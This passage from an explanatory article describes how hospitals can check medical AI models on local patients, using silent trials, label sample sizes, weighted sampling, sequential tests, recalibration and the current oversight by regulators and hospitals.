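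To create a harmful shift in the same records, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. Accuracy fell as the share of older patients grew, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best competing methods. The two experiments are good evidence that D3M can distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one within a group of hospitals. Neither tested whether it can do so at a hospital outside the group, where a new scanner or a different way of recording patients might increase disagreement without reducing accuracy.

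## Checking the model against local labels

Label-free estimates can't distinguish hospital E, where the faint shadows are old scars, from hospital F, where they are early pneumonia. A radiologist could tell the two apart by following up a few dozen of those patients. Any hospital can likewise check a model by finding the correct answers for some of its own patients. It is safest to do this before staff begin to act on the predictions.

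### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients at the hospital that plans to use it, but the staff treating them don't see its outputs, so a bad prediction can't harm anyone or influence the answer used to judge it. Researchers store the predictions and later compare them with the correct answers.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which young children with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original 1,643 kidneys. From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded the model's predictions for new patients without showing them to the doctors. On these 523 kidneys, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%, and checking only the children who needed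 surgery would not have revealed the failure.

The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, but giving the model each child's age and which side the kidney was on raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUC rose to 0.84. They then added the trial's cases to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.92.

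This trial apparently took place at the developers' own hospital, so it doesn't show how the model would do at an unseen site. But the file format could change just as easily when a model moves to another hospital.

Some silent trials need no extra labelling because routine records already contain the correct answers. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial covering 1,052 admissions at a London children's hospital. The model predicted how long each child would stay, and the hospital's records later showed the actual length of stay.

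When local labels are hard to obtain, researchers may run a model silently without them. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial product on 13,802 X-rays from seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. They didn't establish which of these patients had lung cancer, but assumed that 1% did and took the product's sensitivity (95.9%) from 1,282 earlier patients with known cancer. This was enough to estimate the workload (the chosen settings would prioritise about 22% of X-rays), but not to check for missed cancers. If the product had missed half the cancers among one trust's new patients, the reported sensitivity would still have been 95.9%.

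That figure may also be too high for the earlier patients. The researchers used the same 1,282 cases to help choose the settings, and they left out cancers that the original radiologist's report had not described. Two of the eight authors work for companies that supply the product or the platform it runs on.

Practice varies widely. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found that silent trials have no formal guidelines and that some used measures with little clinical value.

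### How many cases a hospital needs

If a model's sensitivity is p, the number of sick patients needed to measure it to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points at 95% confidence, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139, patients with the condition. If 10% of patients have the condition, the hospital must label about 1,390 patients to find that many. If 1% have it, the hospital must label about 13,900. Specificity is much easier to measure because nearly all of the labeled patients don't have the condition.

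Noticing a large failure takes far fewer cases. Suppose the developers of the invented pneumonia model promise a sensitivity of 85%, and a hospital checks the model on 25 patients with pneumonia. If the true sensitivity is 85%, the model will miss eight or more of them only about 3% of the time. If it is 60%, as at the fourth hospital, the model will miss eight or more about 85% of the time. At a prevalence of 10%, the hospital would have to check about 250 X-rays to find 25 patients with pneumonia.

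### Choosing which cases to label

A hospital can save labels by using the model's scores to choose cases. Suppose the fourth hospital has 10,000 X-rays. The model flags 1,750 of them, which staff check anyway. Radiologists then reread a random sample of the cleared X-rays, taking a larger share of those just below the threshold:

| Model's score | X-rays | Checked | Pneumonias found | Each counts as | Estimated pneumonias |
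|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,750 | 1,750 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Just below the threshold | 2,250 | 450 | 68 | 5 | 340 |
| Far below the threshold | 6,000 | 300 | 3 | 20 | 60 |

The model's corrected sensitivity is 60%, or 600 out of 1,000 pneumonias. The correction is needed because radiologists reread only one in five of the borderline X-rays and one in 20 of the lowest-scoring ones, so each pneumonia they found has to count as 5 in the first group and 20 in the second. Without it, the model appears to have found 600 of 671 pneumonias, or 89%, which is better than the developers promised.

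This estimate has a margin of about 6 points and took 750 extra readings. If the radiologists had ignored the scores when choosing among the cleared X-rays, they would have needed about 1,200 readings for the same precision.

Some of the lowest-scoring X-rays are worth labelling, even though almost all of them are normal, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong even when it is confident. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, suggest giving priority to cases on which the model is most uncertain, because models often do worst there. A hospital that labels only those cases could miss a failure caused by a shortcut.

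### Testing as the answers arrive

Hospitals usually get labels a few at a time, and staff will want to check the results before all the labels arrive. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If a hospital applies an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of ten equal batches, using all the labels collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should come with explicit limits on such errors. They describe two tests, one for whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount since before deployment and one for whether it is below a fixed minimum. The fixed minimum suits a new hospital better, because the hospital has no earlier performance of its own to compare with.

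They also recommend sequential tests, which allow repeated looks, as a way to save labels. A simple one for the pneumonia model starts with a total of 1. For each patient with confirmed pneumonia, the hospital multiplies the total by

0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71 if the model flagged the patient
0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67 if the model missed the patient

and raises an alarm if the total reaches 20. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a sensitivity of 60%, divided by its probability at 85%. If the model misses four of the first ten pneumonias, the total is about 6. If it misses five, the total is about 24 and the alarm sounds.

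When the sensitivity really is 85%, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the total does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often or how long staff check it. When the sensitivity is 60%, the alarm goes off after about 20 confirmed pneumonias on average.

The test works only if the confirmed pneumonias include cases the model missed, in their true proportion. If staff confirm pneumonia only in patients the model flagged, every confirmed case counts as a success, and the test can never detect a failure.

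The test is also slow to detect a failure that begins later. After 50 pneumonias at the promised sensitivity, the total will typically be below 0.001, and the hospital would need roughly 60 more pneumonias to detect a fall in sensitivity to 60%. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay by resetting, but it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether the pattern of correct and wrong predictions across patients has changed, to catch a failure in one group that the average would hide. The test needs more labels as the number of patient characteristics grows, and they regard finding the affected group as an unsolved problem.

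### When the labels are wrong

The easiest source of labels for an X-ray model is the reports radiologists already write. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) suggest using software to extract findings from these reports and compare them with the model's output. They caution that such labels may differ in quality from those used in the original validation. The method also doesn't suit models that predict future risk or make measurements radiologists can't easily reproduce.

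The software can misread a report, as when the program in Zech and colleagues' study counted a possible pneumonia as a real one. Radiologists also overlook some pneumonias. Suppose the model finds 60 of 100 pneumonias, and radiologists overlook ten of the 40 it misses. Judged against the reports, the model found 60 of 90, or 67%. If the radiologists can see the model's output and overlook another ten of the 40 because of it, the figure rises to 75%, even though the model still finds only 60 of the 100.

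A model's advice can also change the outcome used to check it. A correct sepsis alert may lead to early treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes the alert look false. In the kidney study, the label was whether the child eventually had surgery. That was a fair test while the surgeons couldn't see the predictions, but once the model is in use, its prediction could influence the decision to operate.

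Hiding the predictions prevents both problems during a silent trial. After the trial, a hospital can ask radiologists to read a random sample of X-rays before they see the model's output. This keeps the labels independent of the model, although the radiologists will still miss some cases.

### Repairing or withdrawing the model

The right response to a failed check depends on which property the model has lost:

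| Response | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the input | Images in the wrong format or with the wrong processing | Differences in patients or labelling |
| Choose a new threshold | Too many or too few flags | Poor ranking or wrong probabilities |
| Recalibrate | Probabilities that are too high or too low | Poor ranking |
| Retrain on local cases | Poor ranking, if there are enough good labels | Information missing from the input |

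A new threshold would have helped the network that missed almost all edema at Stanford despite an AUC of 0.83. Adjustments like this may often be enough, since Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity and calibration often suffer at new sites while sensitivity usually falls only modestly. Thresholds can also need changing long after installation. Brady and colleagues cite a breast-screening product whose users had to set a new threshold after a software update substantially changed the share of women recalled for more tests.

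Recalibration changes the model's predicted probabilities. If 10% of patients had sepsis at the training hospitals and 20% do at the new one, the odds of sepsis before any examination are 1:4 instead of 1:9, which is 2.25 times as high. If sepsis otherwise looks the same at the new hospital, the hospital can multiply every patient's predicted odds by 2.25, which turns a predicted risk of 30% into 49%.

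A model may need more than one repair. Correcting the file format restored most of the kidney model's AUC, but at the original threshold its specificity was still only 26%. After retraining, its specificity was 52% and its sensitivity 99% in the second silent trial. That trial had different patients, so retraining may not account for the whole improvement. But testing on new patients was the right choice, because testing a repair on the cases used to make it overstates how well it works.

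Hospitals can't always make these changes themselves. In January 2024, Brady and colleagues wrote that no approved radiology product could be retrained or tuned locally. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since finalised guidance that lets manufacturers seek advance approval for specified changes. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* still recommends local calibration only where the product supports it and the law permits it.

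If no repair works, or the hospital can't get enough labels to make one, it should stop using the model. Someone needs the authority to do that. Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to decide in advance whom to notify after a failed check and how to work while they look for the cause.

### What hospitals and regulators do

Brady and colleagues say that every site should ideally test a product rigorously on its own data before using it, but that this may not be feasible. At a minimum, they want hospitals to compare their scanners and patients with those in the developer's tests, and to re-evaluate every model at least once a year. European recommendations in *ESR Essentials* also call for local validation in addition to the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union.

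Surveys suggest that many American hospitals do some checking of their predictive models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals using such models in 2023 had tested accuracy on their own data. For 2024, Healthcare Dive reports that 82% had evaluated accuracy and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after installation. The questions may have differed, so the rise from 61% to 82% is not necessarily an improvement. The 2024 figures come from ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, which also reports that fewer hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models, so a hospital that checked only one model out of ten could be included in the higher figures.

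The law puts most of the responsibility on manufacturers. In the United States, they must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. European law also requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on how their devices perform after sale. Neither system generally requires anyone to measure a model's accuracy at each hospital. Incident reports are also a poor way to find silent failures, because someone must first notice the harm and connect it to the model.

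The FDA planned to finalise more specific guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year, according to an October report by Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

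In November 2026, the head of ECRI, a healthcare safety non-profit, said the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. It had also begun accepting reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. The network could combine different hospitals' experience with one product, which nobody routinely did for the Epic sepsis model.

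### Whether to require a check at every hospital

Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the kidney trial and the Adelaide review, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI. The argument for this is strong, because without local labels neither the developer nor the hospital can be sure the model works at that site. If checks are voluntary, they may also be missed at the hospitals where they are hardest to carry out. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those in larger systems.

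The main objection is cost. Brady and colleagues expect continuous monitoring systems to be too expensive for most institutions to build. A small hospital may also have too few patients. At 20 chest X-rays a day and a prevalence of 1%, it would take almost two years to collect the 139 positive cases needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points. If the law demanded that precision, the hospital might have to do without a useful model. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that the technology gap facing rural and independent hospitals can become a gap in care. Exempting small hospitals would keep the models available to them, but their patients would depend on models that nobody had checked locally.

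Requiring hospitals to look for large failures would be easier to justify than requiring precise measurement. For a common condition, a few hundred labelled X-rays, including cleared ones, would usually be enough to reveal a failure as large as the one at the fourth hospital. For a rare condition, even this check could take a small hospital months. Several small hospitals could reach 25 positive cases sooner by combining their results, but a good average across the group could hide a failure at one of them.
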